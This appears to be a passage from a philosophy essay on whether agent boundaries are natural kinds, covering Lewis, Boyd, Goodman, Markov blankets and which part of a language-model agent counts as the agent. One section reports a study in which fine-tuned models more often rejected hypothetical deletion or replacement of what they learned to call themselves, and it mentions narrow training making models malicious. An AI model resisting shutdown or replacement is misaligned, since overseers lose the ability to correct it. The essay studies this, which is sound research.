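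Sider also holds that describing the world in the wrong terms is a mistake even when everything we say is true. Someone who described the cell using E and W could have only true beliefs about it and predict its behavior as well as we do. On Sider's view, this person still carves the world up incorrectly, because we should aim for beliefs that carve at the joints as well as being true.

In *Naturalness*, Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne reject the view that natural terms have a value independent of truth. If they did, a false belief in natural terms would still have some value. But it seems worse to be wrong about whether neutrinos have mass than about many phone numbers. Dorr and Hawthorne think unnatural words are bad only when using them leads us to believe less of what is worth believing. Shamik Dasgupta goes further and asks why naturalness should matter to us at all.

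### How natural is an agent boundary?

To define "agent boundary" in physical terms, we would have to define sensing, acting and deciding using properties like mass and charge. The definition would have to cover cells, people and perhaps machines, which are made of quite different materials. It would be enormously long, so by Lewis's measure the property would have very low naturalness.

Critch's formulas can be short because they leave open how to factor the system into variables. A definition that excluded gerrymandered boundaries would have to specify which variables count, and would probably be much longer as a result.

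Low naturalness need not defeat the case for agent boundaries, since the properties of being a cat or a puddle are also far removed from those of fundamental physics. Lewis offers more support when he compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. The density of matter and the mix of chemical elements change abruptly where Bruce ends, but nothing in particular changes where the chunk ends. Highly natural properties can therefore mark the edge of a thing even if the thing itself belongs to no very natural kind. Lewis adds that a less than perfectly natural property is more natural if it belongs only to well-demarcated things.

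Lewis's test is good at separating physical objects from arbitrary chunks of matter, but it was not meant to identify agents. A cell membrane passes it, and the edge of a biofilm passes a little less clearly, but the surfaces of the moon and of a pacemaker also pass.

### Sparse properties from every science

In *Two Conceptions of Sparse Properties* (2004), Jonathan Schaffer argues that Lewis was too restrictive about which properties belong to the select few usually called "sparse". He defends what he calls the scientific conception, on which sparse properties come from every level of nature that the sciences study, over the fundamental conception, on which they all come from fundamental physics.

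Schaffer's main argument is that Lewis and David Armstrong, whose theory of universals inspired Lewis, placed conflicting demands on sparse properties. They wanted these properties to explain why things resemble one another and what things can do, but also to form a minimal basis for describing the world, with nothing redundant. The explanatory demands favour drawing sparse properties from all the sciences, since two cells, for example, resemble each other in ways that biologists describe and have powers such as dividing and responding to signals. Only the demand for a minimal basis favours stopping at physics, since the physical facts already determine the rest.

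If Schaffer is right, properties involving membranes and gene activity might count as sparse without being defined in terms of mass and charge. V would be sparse because biologists need it to explain what cells do, and W would not, because no science uses it. This also eases Sider's worry about infinite definitions, since a definition of V could start from V itself.

Lewis's measure is considerably weaker if the basis includes the terms of biology, because the definition of "membrane" is then as short as that of "charge", and we can no longer use length to show that charge is more natural. The lengths also depend on which disciplines count as sciences. If political science counts, "national border" might enter the basis as easily as "membrane". We could exclude it by requiring that a real science use natural properties, but then we would need some other way to tell which properties are natural.

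The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Karen Bennett's stricter proposal for admitting higher-level properties. She imagines a complex particle, the "schmoton", whose instances are all duplicates and which appears in fundamental laws. Being a schmoton might then be perfectly natural even though the facts about simpler particles determine where the schmotons are. Membranes would not qualify this way, since no two are exactly alike and they don't appear in fundamental laws.

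On Schaffer's view, whether agent boundaries are natural depends on whether some science needs the concept. Karl Friston and others who work on the free energy principle would say that theirs does, but Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that Markov blankets can mark these boundaries without strong further assumptions. A realist like Schaffer would have to leave the question open until this dispute is settled.

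### Putnam's permutations

Even if V is more natural than W, an AI might have W in mind where we have V. Lewis also used naturalness to explain what words and thoughts are about, so one might hope that the greater naturalness of V would make V what the AI has in mind too.

He was answering a problem from Hilary Putnam, who argued that we can reinterpret all our words without changing any sentence's truth value. Suppose a world contains only a bacterium, a pebble and a droplet, with the bacterium inside the droplet. We can reassign the words as follows.

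| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the bacterium" | the bacterium | the pebble |
| "the pebble" | the pebble | the droplet |
| "the droplet" | the droplet | the bacterium |
| "is alive" | true of the bacterium | true of the pebble |
| "is inside" | relates bacterium to droplet | relates pebble to bacterium |

"The bacterium is alive" is still true, because "the bacterium" now refers to the pebble and "is alive" is now true of the pebble. "The bacterium is inside the droplet" is also still true, and "the pebble is alive" is still false. The method works for any number of things. If π is the rule that assigns each thing its replacement, a name for x becomes a name for π(x), and a predicate that was true of x becomes true of π(x). A sentence that applies a predicate to a name is therefore true after the change exactly when it was true before. Since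 each thing replaces exactly one thing (possibly itself), sentences about everything or something also keep their truth values.

So the truth of our sentences can't by itself determine what our words refer to. One natural reply is that "bacterium" refers to bacteria because bacteria, not pebbles, cause us to use the word. Putnam answered that this reply is just more theory. It adds a sentence containing the word "cause", and we can reinterpret that sentence along with all the others.

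Lewis (1984) argues in *Putnam's Paradox* that this misunderstands what a constraint on reference is. The constraint requires that bacteria actually cause our use of the word, not just that some sentence about causes come out true. Lewis's own constraint, however, is based on naturalness rather than causes. He holds that more natural things and classes are more eligible to be what a word refers to, and that the correct interpretation is the one that best balances eligibility against making what we say true.

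The permuted meaning of "is alive" is less natural than the usual one because to define it we would ordinarily have to define being alive and then specify the permutation π as well. In a world of three things, the permuted predicate applies only to the pebble, which isn't very unnatural, but in a world like ours it could apply to scattered pebbles, doorknobs and parts of clouds. Philosophers use the term *reference magnetism* for the view that our words tend to refer to more natural properties.

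Lewis thought a full theory should begin with people's beliefs and desires and treat language afterwards. If a distant planet fit our description of Earth slightly better than Earth does, a simpler theory based only on fit and naturalness could make all our names refer to things there, since those things would be just as natural as the ones here. The fuller theory can avoid this result because our conventions for using words don't concern a distant planet.

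Magnetism does not decide between close rivals, as Lewis acknowledged. W. V. Quine had asked what makes "rabbit" refer to rabbits rather than to temporal stages of rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. Lewis thought these alternatives were at most slightly less eligible than rabbits. The cell and the biofilm are similarly close rivals, as are a patient's body with the pacemaker and the body without it. So magnetism may exclude W, but it offers little help in meeting the requirement of specification.

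Eligibility can also favour the wrong candidate. Williams (2007) describes conditions under which it gives the wrong results for language in general. A sphere with a radius of one metre around a person's centre of mass is far easier to define in physical terms than an agent's boundary. If we had said little about what we meant by a person's boundary, Lewis's measure might favour the sphere.

### Would an AI's concepts be drawn to natural properties?

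Lewis's theory is about how to interpret a thinker who already has certain dispositions, with a presumption in favor of the more natural content. The theory doesn't involve natural properties pulling on a mind as it learns, though the word "magnetism" may suggest this. Lewis explicitly denied that "we're built to take a special interest in natural properties".

Suppose engineers train a network to report whether the gene in a cell is active, and all the training cells come from cultures without the toxin. E is then always 0, so V and W agree in every training case. If the network's dispositions fit both equally well, magnetism implies that its reports are about V. But when the toxin is present, V and W disagree, and the network's report can match only one of them. Which one it matches depends on its training data and its inductive bias, which is its tendency to generalise in one way rather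 than another when the data allow both.

If the network follows W, an interpreter could say that its reports were about W all along, since W fits its behaviour better, or that they were about V and the network is now making mistakes. Naturalness might help decide between these descriptions. But the reports are the same either way, and anyone who relied on them to protect the cell would be misled.

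Reference magnetism therefore doesn't meet the requirement of agreement, at least in the sense that matters for safety. The theory allows a system to mean the right thing and still get it systematically wrong, and agreement in meaning would be somewhat reassuring only if the system also acted on that meaning.

Recent papers on whether language models refer to anything seem to appeal mostly to causes and history and make little use of magnetism. Steffen Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that names and certain other terms in a model's output inherit their reference from the human texts in its training data. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, criticizes a similar argument, objecting that a term's history does not in general ground its reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) treats the appeal to history as powerful but raises the concern that it makes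 reference too thin. These accounts leave a similar gap, because a model's word "person" might refer to people because ours does, while some other variable inside the model controls how it treats them.

To get from natural properties to what an AI learns, we need the further premise that systems trained as this one was tend to learn natural properties rather than unnatural ones that fit the data equally well. This is an empirical claim. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) describes modern networks as starting unorganised and acquiring their structure during training, so we can't assume that the right divisions were there from the start.

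Dorr and Hawthorne suggest something close to the missing premise, namely that, other things being equal, the more natural a property is, the larger the share of physically possible worlds in which someone refers to it. If there are intelligent beings elsewhere, they are much more likely to have a word for triangles than a word for figures with three to five sides whose longest side is at most one and a half times the length of the shortest. The natural abstraction hypothesis, as AISafety.info's *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis?* presents it, is bolder and implies that even a very powerful AI would think in concepts humans can understand.

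Whether the premise is plausible depends on which kind of naturalness it uses. Lewis observes that people had words for sticks, cats and stars long before they had words for the colour and flavour of quarks. By his measure, some of the most natural properties were among the last we learned to talk about. A premise that ranked properties by their distance from physics would therefore fit human learners poorly, and there is little reason to expect it to fit a network trained largely on human writing any better. A more promising premise would rank properties by how much they help a learner predict what it observes. Agent boundaries might rank high on that scale, but the ranking would depend partly on what the learner observes, whereas Lewis's naturalness is the same for every observer.

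## Boundaries as clusters of properties held together by causes

Agent boundaries rank low on Lewis's measure because their definition in the language of physics would be so long. The philosopher of science Richard Boyd thought that many natural kinds don't need such a definition. From the late 1980s he argued that a kind can be a family of properties that tend to occur together because something causes them to. Some of the properties may help bring about the others, or an underlying mechanism may maintain them all. Boyd called these families homeostatic property clusters, by analogy with how a body keeps its temperature steady.

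Species are the usual example. Tigers tend to have stripes, long canine teeth and retractable claws, and common descent, interbreeding and shared ways of developing keep these properties together. A tiger born without stripes is still a tiger, because no single property in the cluster is necessary. A hybrid may have enough of the properties to be a borderline case. Boyd held that there may then be no fact about whether it belongs to the kind, and that a sharper definition would only add a boundary that the causes don't produce. The causes also explain why induction works. If the same causes produce the teeth and the claws, finding the teeth gives us reason to expect the claws.

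Two later philosophers require less of a kind. Muhammad Ali Khalidi drops the requirement of homeostasis and treats a kind as a node in a network of causes, where a few core properties together cause many others. Gold fits this description because having 79 protons leads to its density and resistance to corrosion, although nothing repairs a gold atom that loses a proton. Matthew Slater drops the requirement of a mechanism altogether. On his stability account, properties can form a kind if having some of them makes the rest probable and would still do so under a suitable range of changed conditions. For example, an electron's mass and charge always occur together, though nobody knows of a mechanism that keeps them together.

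### Why the properties of agents should go together

Boyd's account is the most demanding of the three, but living things seem to fit it well. Four properties we associate with agents are causal separation from their surroundings, self-maintenance, unified action and reproduction.

A bacterium keeps many chemicals inside it at concentrations far from those outside. Without a membrane, the concentrations would soon even out, so the cell needs causal separation from its surroundings. Membranes wear out, so the cell also has to repair them. Repair takes energy and materials from outside, and the cell gets more of these if its parts act together, for instance by swimming toward sugar. Accidents eventually destroy every cell, so we can observe only lineages whose members reproduced. Natural selection among the descendants then tends to improve the membrane, the repair and the swimming.

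These causes form a loop, since food supplies what the cell needs to maintain its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemistry that drives the search for food. A cell with a badly torn membrane soon stops moving, dividing and repairing itself. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, describes an "organisational" account of agency based on this loop. Its central idea is closure of constraints, meaning that the parts of a system depend on one another and together produce and maintain the whole. On this account, agency is the activity of the parts that regulate the system's dealings with its environment, such as the flagellum that moves a bacterium toward food.

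*A Matter of Time* develops a version of this account in which the parts act, decay and regenerate at different speeds, so closure exists only over a period of time. It treats Markov blankets as "derived modeling tools" for describing such systems. Pendulums, power grids and candles may also have similar statistical descriptions, so finding a blanket would be evidence of separation but little evidence of the other three properties.

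Critch's definition of a living system includes a related clause, which requires the system's decisions to help keep its boundary and its decision rule in place. The cluster theorist instead makes the empirical claim that systems with one of the four properties usually have the others, which a survey of cases could refute. The organisational account is also stricter than Critch's clause in that it requires a system to do work to maintain itself. A pebble might satisfy Critch's clause on a literal reading, because the rule "stay as you are" describes it well for centuries. But it does no work to remain a pebble, whereas a cell would fall apart if it stopped working.

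### Seven cases

The table applies the four criteria to two easy cases and five harder ones.

| Case | Causal separation | Self-maintenance | Unified action | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes, by its membrane | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human | Yes, by skin, gut lining and immune system | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Lichen | Partly: fungal tissue surrounds the algae | Yes, but the partners do it jointly | Little beyond growth | Partly: some fragments carry both partners, but fungal spores travel alone |
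| Ant colony | Partly: it has a nest, but foragers roam | Yes | Yes | Yes, through new queens |
| Tumour | Poor: it invades tissue and uses the host's blood supply | Partly: it relies on the host | Little: its cells compete | Its cells divide, but it rarely outlives its host |
| Firm | Partly: staff go home and information leaks | Yes: it replaces staff and equipment | Often | Rarely, by spinning off another firm |
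| Language-model agent | Depends on what we count as the agent | No: its operators run and repair it | Usually, within a conversation | Other people and programs copy it |

Only the bacterium and the human have all four properties, but the table includes lichens and colonies, which philosophers discuss because they are difficult cases. The properties would be much more strongly correlated in a random sample of objects, which would include many stones and puddles with almost none of them and many beetles with all four.

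Some of the failures also have a pattern that the realist can explain. Nearly all the workers in an ant colony leave no offspring, and the colony acts as a unit. The cells of a tumour each leave descendants, and selection favours whichever divide fastest, even at the expense of the rest. The fungus in a lichen can reproduce without its algae, and lichens fall somewhere in between. So a group seems to act as a unit to the extent that its parts can't reproduce separately. If the cluster were an accident, we wouldn't expect the properties to fail together like this. Firms don't fit the pattern, since employees have children whether or not the firm survives. Wages and contracts presumably unify a firm instead.

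The bacterium may be a weaker example than it seems, because so many bacteria live in biofilms that the lone cell with all four properties may be the exception.

### Bees that are organisms but not agents

The ant colony raises a further difficulty, because its properties don't all belong to the same thing. Mann (2024), in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart*, argues that biology needs three concepts of an individual. An evolutionary individual belongs to a population on which natural selection acts. An organism has a centred metabolic network, in which a few highly connected reactions and substances link the chemistry of the whole. The parts of an agential individual sense and respond in ways that ultimately help the whole persist.

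Mann's main example is the honeybee. A hive contains one fertile queen, 20,000 to 40,000 effectively sterile workers, and a few hundred drones. Lineages form at the level of the hive, so the hive is an evolutionary individual. Mann thinks the hive is also the agent, because its survival matters more to a worker than her own. But the organism is the individual bee, because each bee has its own metabolism.

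One could try to avoid this result by defining organisms as groups of parts that cooperate closely and rarely conflict, which would make the hive an organism. But many who favour such definitions add that a part of a larger organism is not itself an organism, or is one only to a lesser degree. The honeybee would then largely not count as an organism, while the solitary blue-banded bee, which has much the same anatomy and physiology, still would. Mann finds this implausible and bases the concept of an organism on metabolism instead.

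Honeypot ants show the same split. Up to half the workers in a colony store food in their swollen abdomens and spend their lives hanging from the roof of the nest, where the other ants feed from them. These workers are alive by any standard and turn food into energy for themselves, but Mann compares their role to that of fat cells.

If Mann is right, there are at least two good candidates for the boundary in these cases. The bee's outer surface bounds an organism, and the edge of the hive bounds an agent. Both involve self-maintenance, but the bee maintains a metabolism and the hive maintains a society. Mann agrees that the three kinds of individual often coincide, and a cluster theorist could say this is because the same causes usually produce all three. But the theorist can't assume that the boundary of an organism is also the boundary of an agent.

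The weak point in Mann's argument is the claim about what matters to the bee. Mann admits it is unclear whether drones put the hive's goals first. It isn't obvious how anyone would find out, or even what we would need to observe to be sure about the workers.

### Does agency explain anything?

This problem is central to *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025), a critique in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology* of the view that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that the view is theoretically unsound and find no evidence that it could advance experimental research.

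Their argument depends on how we identify a goal. If a goal is any state that a system reliably reaches despite disturbances, then death is a goal of every animal, since animals reach it from many starting points and by many routes. We could exclude death by counting only states that help the organism survive and reproduce, but natural selection already explains why organisms tend toward those. Or we could require the organism to represent its goals mentally, but then only animals with complex nervous systems would qualify. None of these options identifies a further property, common to yeast, ferns and mammals, for the word "agency" to name. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, traditionally used for human behaviour, and on that view the bacterium doesn't belong in the table.

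The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, replied that the critique's target is too broad, though he agrees that anyone who says mechanisms and selection can't explain agency would need strong proof. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, see a more modest use for goals in biology. Explanations that mention goals can be shorter and take less computation than step-by-step ones, and they can suggest hypotheses about how something works.

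The critique is weaker against the cluster view than against its main target. A cluster theorist can agree that natural selection explains goal-directedness, because selection is one of the causes that hold the cluster together. The theorist can also describe bacteria in terms of membranes, repair, coordinated movement and division without mentioning goals. But a natural kind should improve our predictions. If biologists lose nothing by studying these properties separately, there is little reason to think that "agent" names a kind in addition to "cell" and "animal".

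Fulda tries to show that the concept does have a use in explanation. He compares the organisational account with an "ecological" one, on which a goal is a state that a system tends to reach by choosing among possible responses according to what its surroundings offer. When a cheetah chases a gazelle, it turns whichever way the gazelle jumps. If we know the cheetah's goal, we can work out what it would have done had the gazelle jumped the other way. We couldn't work that out from a list of its actual muscle contractions.

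Fulda thinks the organisational account handles such cases badly. It identifies an animal's goal with its continued existence, but an animal that fails to catch an insect usually survives, even though it has failed at something. The ecological account handles these cases well, but it doesn't say what an agent must be made of or draw a strict line between agents and other things. He proposes using the two accounts in stages. Biologists would first identify agency by its large-scale behaviour, as physicists identify viscosity, which honey and water share although their molecules differ. They would then use closure of constraints to explain what produces the behaviour.

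The first stage, looking for a stable pattern, resembles Slater's account of kinds, and the second, looking for the pattern's causes, resembles Boyd's. The stages have different implications for boundaries. On the ecological account, agency is a property of the whole system of organism and environment, so a bacterium's agency belongs to the bacterium together with the glucose around it. Agency could then be a natural kind even though it doesn't stop at the membrane. Only the organisational account gives a reason for there to be a boundary, which is that living things have to build one.

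### Which part of a language model is the agent?

Language-model agents don't build theirs, and it is much less clear where they end. Training produces a set of numbers, the weights, and a company may run the same weights on many machines in many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review several candidates for the individual:

- the model, meaning the weights and architecture
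- a physical instance, meaning a piece of hardware running the model
- a virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware
- a thread, meaning the sequence of virtual instances that take over a conversation from one another
- a persona, meaning a stable character with fairly consistent values and traits.

The model behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts what it will do. Physical instances are no better as candidates for the agent, because one conversation may move from a server in New York to others in Texas and California, and a single chip handles several conversations at the same time. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours threads, which survive even if the company switches to another model halfway through a conversation.

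Beckmann and Butlin prefer virtual instances to threads because of how language models carry information forward. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores intermediate results for each token that later steps can use. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, predicting what follows the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier tokens. These links carry something like plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", they found a representation of "rabbit" before the model wrote any of the line. A new model that takes over the conversation can't use the stored results, so it has to process the transcript again and form its own, and it may end up with a different rhyme.

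These links give a virtual instance a kind of internal unity, but they don't separate it from its surroundings the way a membrane does, because whatever the user types goes into the same store. For agents that use tools, *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) lists further components: a prompt stating what the agent is, the accumulated output of earlier steps, and possibly records that the system retrieves from an external database. Whether the database is part of the agent is a question much like the one about the pacemaker.

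Personas come closest to a cluster in Boyd's sense. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. The traits seem to shift together because the training moves the network's activity along a single direction that affects many of them. Beckmann and Butlin also report a small experiment on what sustains a persona. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation that had drawn it into claiming to be conscious, then asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they moved only the stored results for the model's own earlier words about 15 percent toward its usual assistant character, it called itself a language model all ten times. A persona therefore appears to sustain itself partly by drawing on its own past activity, though they call the results preliminary.

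But this mechanism holds together a set of values and manners, not a boundary, and thousands of unconnected conversations can have the same persona at once. The persona could therefore be a good natural kind without marking where any one agent stops. Beckmann and Butlin end with three serious candidates and don't choose between them: the virtual instance, the part of it in which a single persona is active, and the machinery in the model that produces a given persona wherever it appears.

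Perhaps the models themselves treat one of these boundaries as their own. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested how easily training can change which boundary that is. They trained copies of five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues that identified the model with its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They filtered the dialogues to remove any preference, intention or value judgment. They then asked the models to choose among options in hypothetical situations, such as a plan to delete the weights. The table gives averages over the five models. Its first column of figures shows how much more often each trained version rejected the end of what it had learned to call itself than the untrained model did.

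| What the model learned it was | Rejects its own end (change in percentage points) | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | +45 | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its running process | +52 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Its model family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 28% |
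| Its goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 13% |

In 14 of 20 comparisons, the versions objected less than before to losing things they had not learned to identify with, so they didn't simply become more protective in general.

An animal that defended the wrong boundary would soon die, so the circle of upkeep largely determines what it defends. Nothing comparable constrains these models, and training on a modest amount of text could lead the same network to protect any of five boundaries. This counts against treating them as ordinary members of the cluster. The result also gives the realist some support, because no one trained the models to protect anything, yet they tended to protect whatever they had learned to call "I". But they may have picked up that connection from human writing, in which case it reflects the human cluster and isn't independent evidence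 for a wider one. Hao and Ho trained each version only once and tested only stated choices in imagined situations, so the models might behave differently if they could really act.

### How many exceptions a cluster can absorb

The realist's general reply to the hard cases is that cluster kinds have borderline members, so a lichen does not refute the agent cluster, just as a hybrid does not refute the existence of tigers. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, argues that our ordinary concept of agency already allows for degrees. We think someone who steals bread for fun has more control over the act than someone who steals it to feed a starving family, but we regard both as agents.

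DiFrisco and Gawne distrust this kind of gradualism. The capacity for flight evolved gradually, but it doesn't help to say that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly to a lesser degree. Similarly, a tumour that has a little of each property might be just a tumour rather than an agent to a small degree.

Borderline cases are harmless only while they are few enough for induction to work, and we can say roughly how few that is. Suppose we meet a system that is causally separate, maintains itself and acts as a unit, and we infer that it reproduces. If a proportion r of such systems reproduce, the inference is right with probability r, and the number of exceptions for each regular case is

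(1 − r) / r.

An inference that is right 90 percent of the time therefore has one exception for every nine regular cases, and one that is right 99 percent of the time has one for every 99. The inference also has to be more accurate than a guess based on how common reproduction is among things in general. A biologist looking for hypotheses might be content with 90 percent, but someone who relied on the cluster to keep people from harm would want a much more reliable inference.

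How common exceptions are depends on how we classify bacteria in biofilms. If they are regular cases, exceptions among bacteria are rare. But Penesyan and colleagues report estimates that 40 to 80 percent of bacteria and archaea live in biofilms. If living in a biofilm deprives a cell of unified action, the inference from the other three properties to unified action would be right for only 20 to 60 percent of bacteria and archaea.

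Whether the exceptions resemble one another matters as well as how many there are. Isolated exceptions, such as a sterile mule or a patient on a ventilator, leave the cluster intact because each has its own explanation. Similar exceptions suggest a second kind, as with jade. Colonies and firms both combine coordinated action with porous boundaries, and we may learn more by studying them together than by treating each as a defective animal. Language-model agents are a clearer example. They act in a fairly unified way but don't maintain or reproduce themselves, and they share this combination because people build them in similar ways. If they came to outnumber animals, acting as a unit would become poor evidence of self-maintenance, even if animals stayed the same. The realist would then do better to recognise two clusters than to call most agents borderline.

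Humans would remain clear members of the original cluster. Most of what we know about cells and animals, such as that a breach of the boundary tends to harm the whole, would still apply to them. But the result also depends on which properties we list. Potter uses eight criteria for the kind of control that makes an agent the cause of its own actions. *A Matter of Time* uses four conditions (autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness), and allows that a system may meet some without the others. If we leave reproduction off our own list, firms fit the cluster much better, and if we add metabolism, honeybee hives fit it worse. Although Boyd was a realist about kinds, he held that which clusters count as kinds depends partly on what a discipline is trying to explain.

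## The view that boundaries are drawn by convention or interest

Boyd held that which clusters count as kinds depends partly on a discipline's aims. Conventionalists go much further and hold that another community could divide the world differently without making a mistake. The best-known argument for this view is Nelson Goodman's, which is based on the word "grue".

### Goodman's symmetry argument

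The obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a time, whereas "green" simply names a colour. Goodman replied by inventing a second word, "bleen". An object is bleen if someone examines it before the future time t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green. A community that grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as its basic colour words would have to mention t to define "green" and "blue".

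| Word | Applies to an object examined before t if it is | Applies to any other object if it is |
|---|---|---|
| grue | green | blue |
| bleen | blue | green |
| green | grue | bleen |
| blue | bleen | grue |

The last two rows have the same form as the first two, with the words exchanged. Any rule that depends only on the form of a definition will therefore rule out "grue" when we apply it and "green" when they do. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, considers three possible faults in "grue": its reference to time and place, the way we define it, and the unnaturalness of the property. The symmetry undermines the first two objections. The third, which is Lewis's answer, survives, but it relies on metaphysics as well as logic.

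Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. A predicate is entrenched to the extent that people have used it to make predictions. "Green" has a long record of such use and "grue" has almost none, so when the two lead to conflicting predictions from the same evidence, we should project "green". This makes projectibility depend on the history of a language. A community with a long record of using "grue" would apparently be entitled to expect a blue emerald after t, just as we would be entitled to expect a green one. At most one community would be right, but on Goodman's account both would have reasoned properly.

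Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that the symmetry between "grue" and "green" undermines Goodman's riddle. If no further fact favours either vocabulary, the two either express the same facts in different notation or differ in a way that nobody can express. Either way, we shouldn't expect a theory of induction to choose between them. If further facts break the symmetry, they may give us a reason to choose.

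### What the symmetry does to a boundary

The two-bit cell has the same structure. For someone who takes E (the toxin) and W as basic, V (the gene) is the compound.

The probabilities are less symmetrical than the definitions. In the original example, E and V share no information, while E and W share 0.21 bits, so someone looking for a clean boundary would choose V. But that choice reverses if the cell changes slightly, so that the gene is active with probability 0.9 when the toxin is present and 0.1 when it is absent.

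| E (outside) | V (inside) | W = E xor V | Original probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

W is now 1 with probability 0.1 whether or not the toxin is there, so E and W are independent. V is 1 with probability 0.18 overall, and the mutual information between E and V is H(0.18) − H(0.1), or about 0.21 bits. This reverses which description is clean and which is leaky.

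This matters if a system is instructed to minimise leakage across boundaries. Suppose it describes the original cell by E and W and measures a leak of 0.21 bits. It could stop the leak by making the gene respond to the toxin as in the last column, but by our measure this would open a leak of 0.21 bits where there was none. Norton points out that such vocabularies are only different notations, and we and the system could agree on every probability and the result of every experiment. But the instruction to minimise leakage would require different actions in the two notations.

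Facts about causes may still favor one of V and W over the other. When someone adds toxin to the original cell, V stays the same and W flips, and a person who thinks in terms of W can observe this too. Whether this is a reason to treat V as the inside depends on whether we want "inside" to mean what stays the same when the surroundings change. A conventionalist would call this a decision about what the word means.

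### Many real divisions

The philosopher of biology John Dupré holds a less radical view, which he calls promiscuous realism. On this view, many ways of sorting things reflect real similarities and differences, these ways cut across one another, and our interests determine which of them we use. For example, botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family because of real similarities between the plants. Cooks and florists group the same plants differently, but also by real features, such as flavour and appearance.

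A full conventionalist denies that similarities privilege any grouping independently of our interests. Goodman eventually went at least this far. He called his later position "irrealism", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* discusses together with his idea of "worldmaking". He held that we make worlds by making descriptions and that there is no ready-made world for all of them to match. On Dupré's view, a classification can fail, because people can hope that a grouping will support predictions and find that it doesn't.

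Promiscuous realism supports W more than one might expect. Suppose an engineer wants to use the gene as a sensor for the toxin. W is then 1 exactly when the sensor is wrong, whether it misses the toxin or gives a false alarm. In the original cell, the sensor is wrong 18 percent of the time and detects the toxin in only one out of ten cases when it is present. After the change, it is wrong 10 percent of the time and detects the toxin in nine out of ten such cases. The change that looked like a breach of the cell's boundary is an improvement to the engineer, who has good reason to track W.

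So W isn't simply gerrymandered, and whether V or W is the better variable depends on what we want to know. But we can imagine someone who would want to track nearly any odd variable, so promiscuous realism excludes little unless we also say whose interests count. This is rarely a problem in biology. A physician treating a stubborn infection may care about the whole biofilm and a geneticist about the single cell, and each can see why the other divides things differently. But an AI with quite different aims might have no use for either division.

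### Are Markov blankets in the model or in the world?

The dispute over Markov blankets raises the same question about a specific piece of mathematics. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish Pearl blankets, which are tools in statistics and machine learning, from Friston blankets, which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. They argue that the success of Pearl blankets as tools doesn't justify belief in Friston blankets. The mathematics doesn't imply that anything in the world corresponds to a blanket. If further metaphysical assumptions supply that link, the case for real boundaries rests mostly on those assumptions.

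Bruineberg and colleagues discuss, as one of their examples, a 2013 simulation by Friston in which particles move through a "primordial soup" under short-range forces. Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically, labelled the eight most densely coupled ones "internal", and traced the Markov blanket around them. On a plot, the blanket particles surround the internal ones much as a membrane would. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising because the particles are crowded and mostly affect their neighbours. They also point out that the result depended on choices Friston didn't justify, such as counting electrochemical influences but not the Newtonian forces also in the simulation.

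In a network of variables, the blanket of a node consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. One must therefore choose a node before finding its blanket. Including the other causes of its effects creates a further problem, which Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer can make a patient's spinal neurons fire, and so can a command from the patient's brain. The blanket of the brain's command has to include the spinal neurons, since the command affects them. It also has to include the hammer, even though the hammer is outside the patient's body, because once we know that the neurons fired, learning that the hammer struck makes a command from the brain less likely.

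We could count the spinal neurons as internal and treat the leg's movement as the action. But someone else could kick the leg, and that kick would be part of the blanket. The equation can be satisfied without separating what the patient does from what happens to them.

A finer model might help, since the hammer affects spinal neurons only indirectly. It strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal. But a modeler can always add a closer cause, and has to decide where to stop. Researchers usually choose the simplest model that accounts for their data, so where the boundary falls also depends on the data. For example, an analysis of brain scans that average over many neurons can't find a blanket around a single neuron.

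The paper drew more than thirty published commentaries. In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) replies that the two kinds of blanket are one mathematical object in two settings, static inference and systems that change over time. Ramstead compares them to the number 1, which is the same number among the natural numbers, where nothing lies between it and 2, and among the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do. Ramstead may be right about the mathematics, but the charge was about what the mathematics represents, and two uses of the same equation can differ in whether anything in the world corresponds to its terms.

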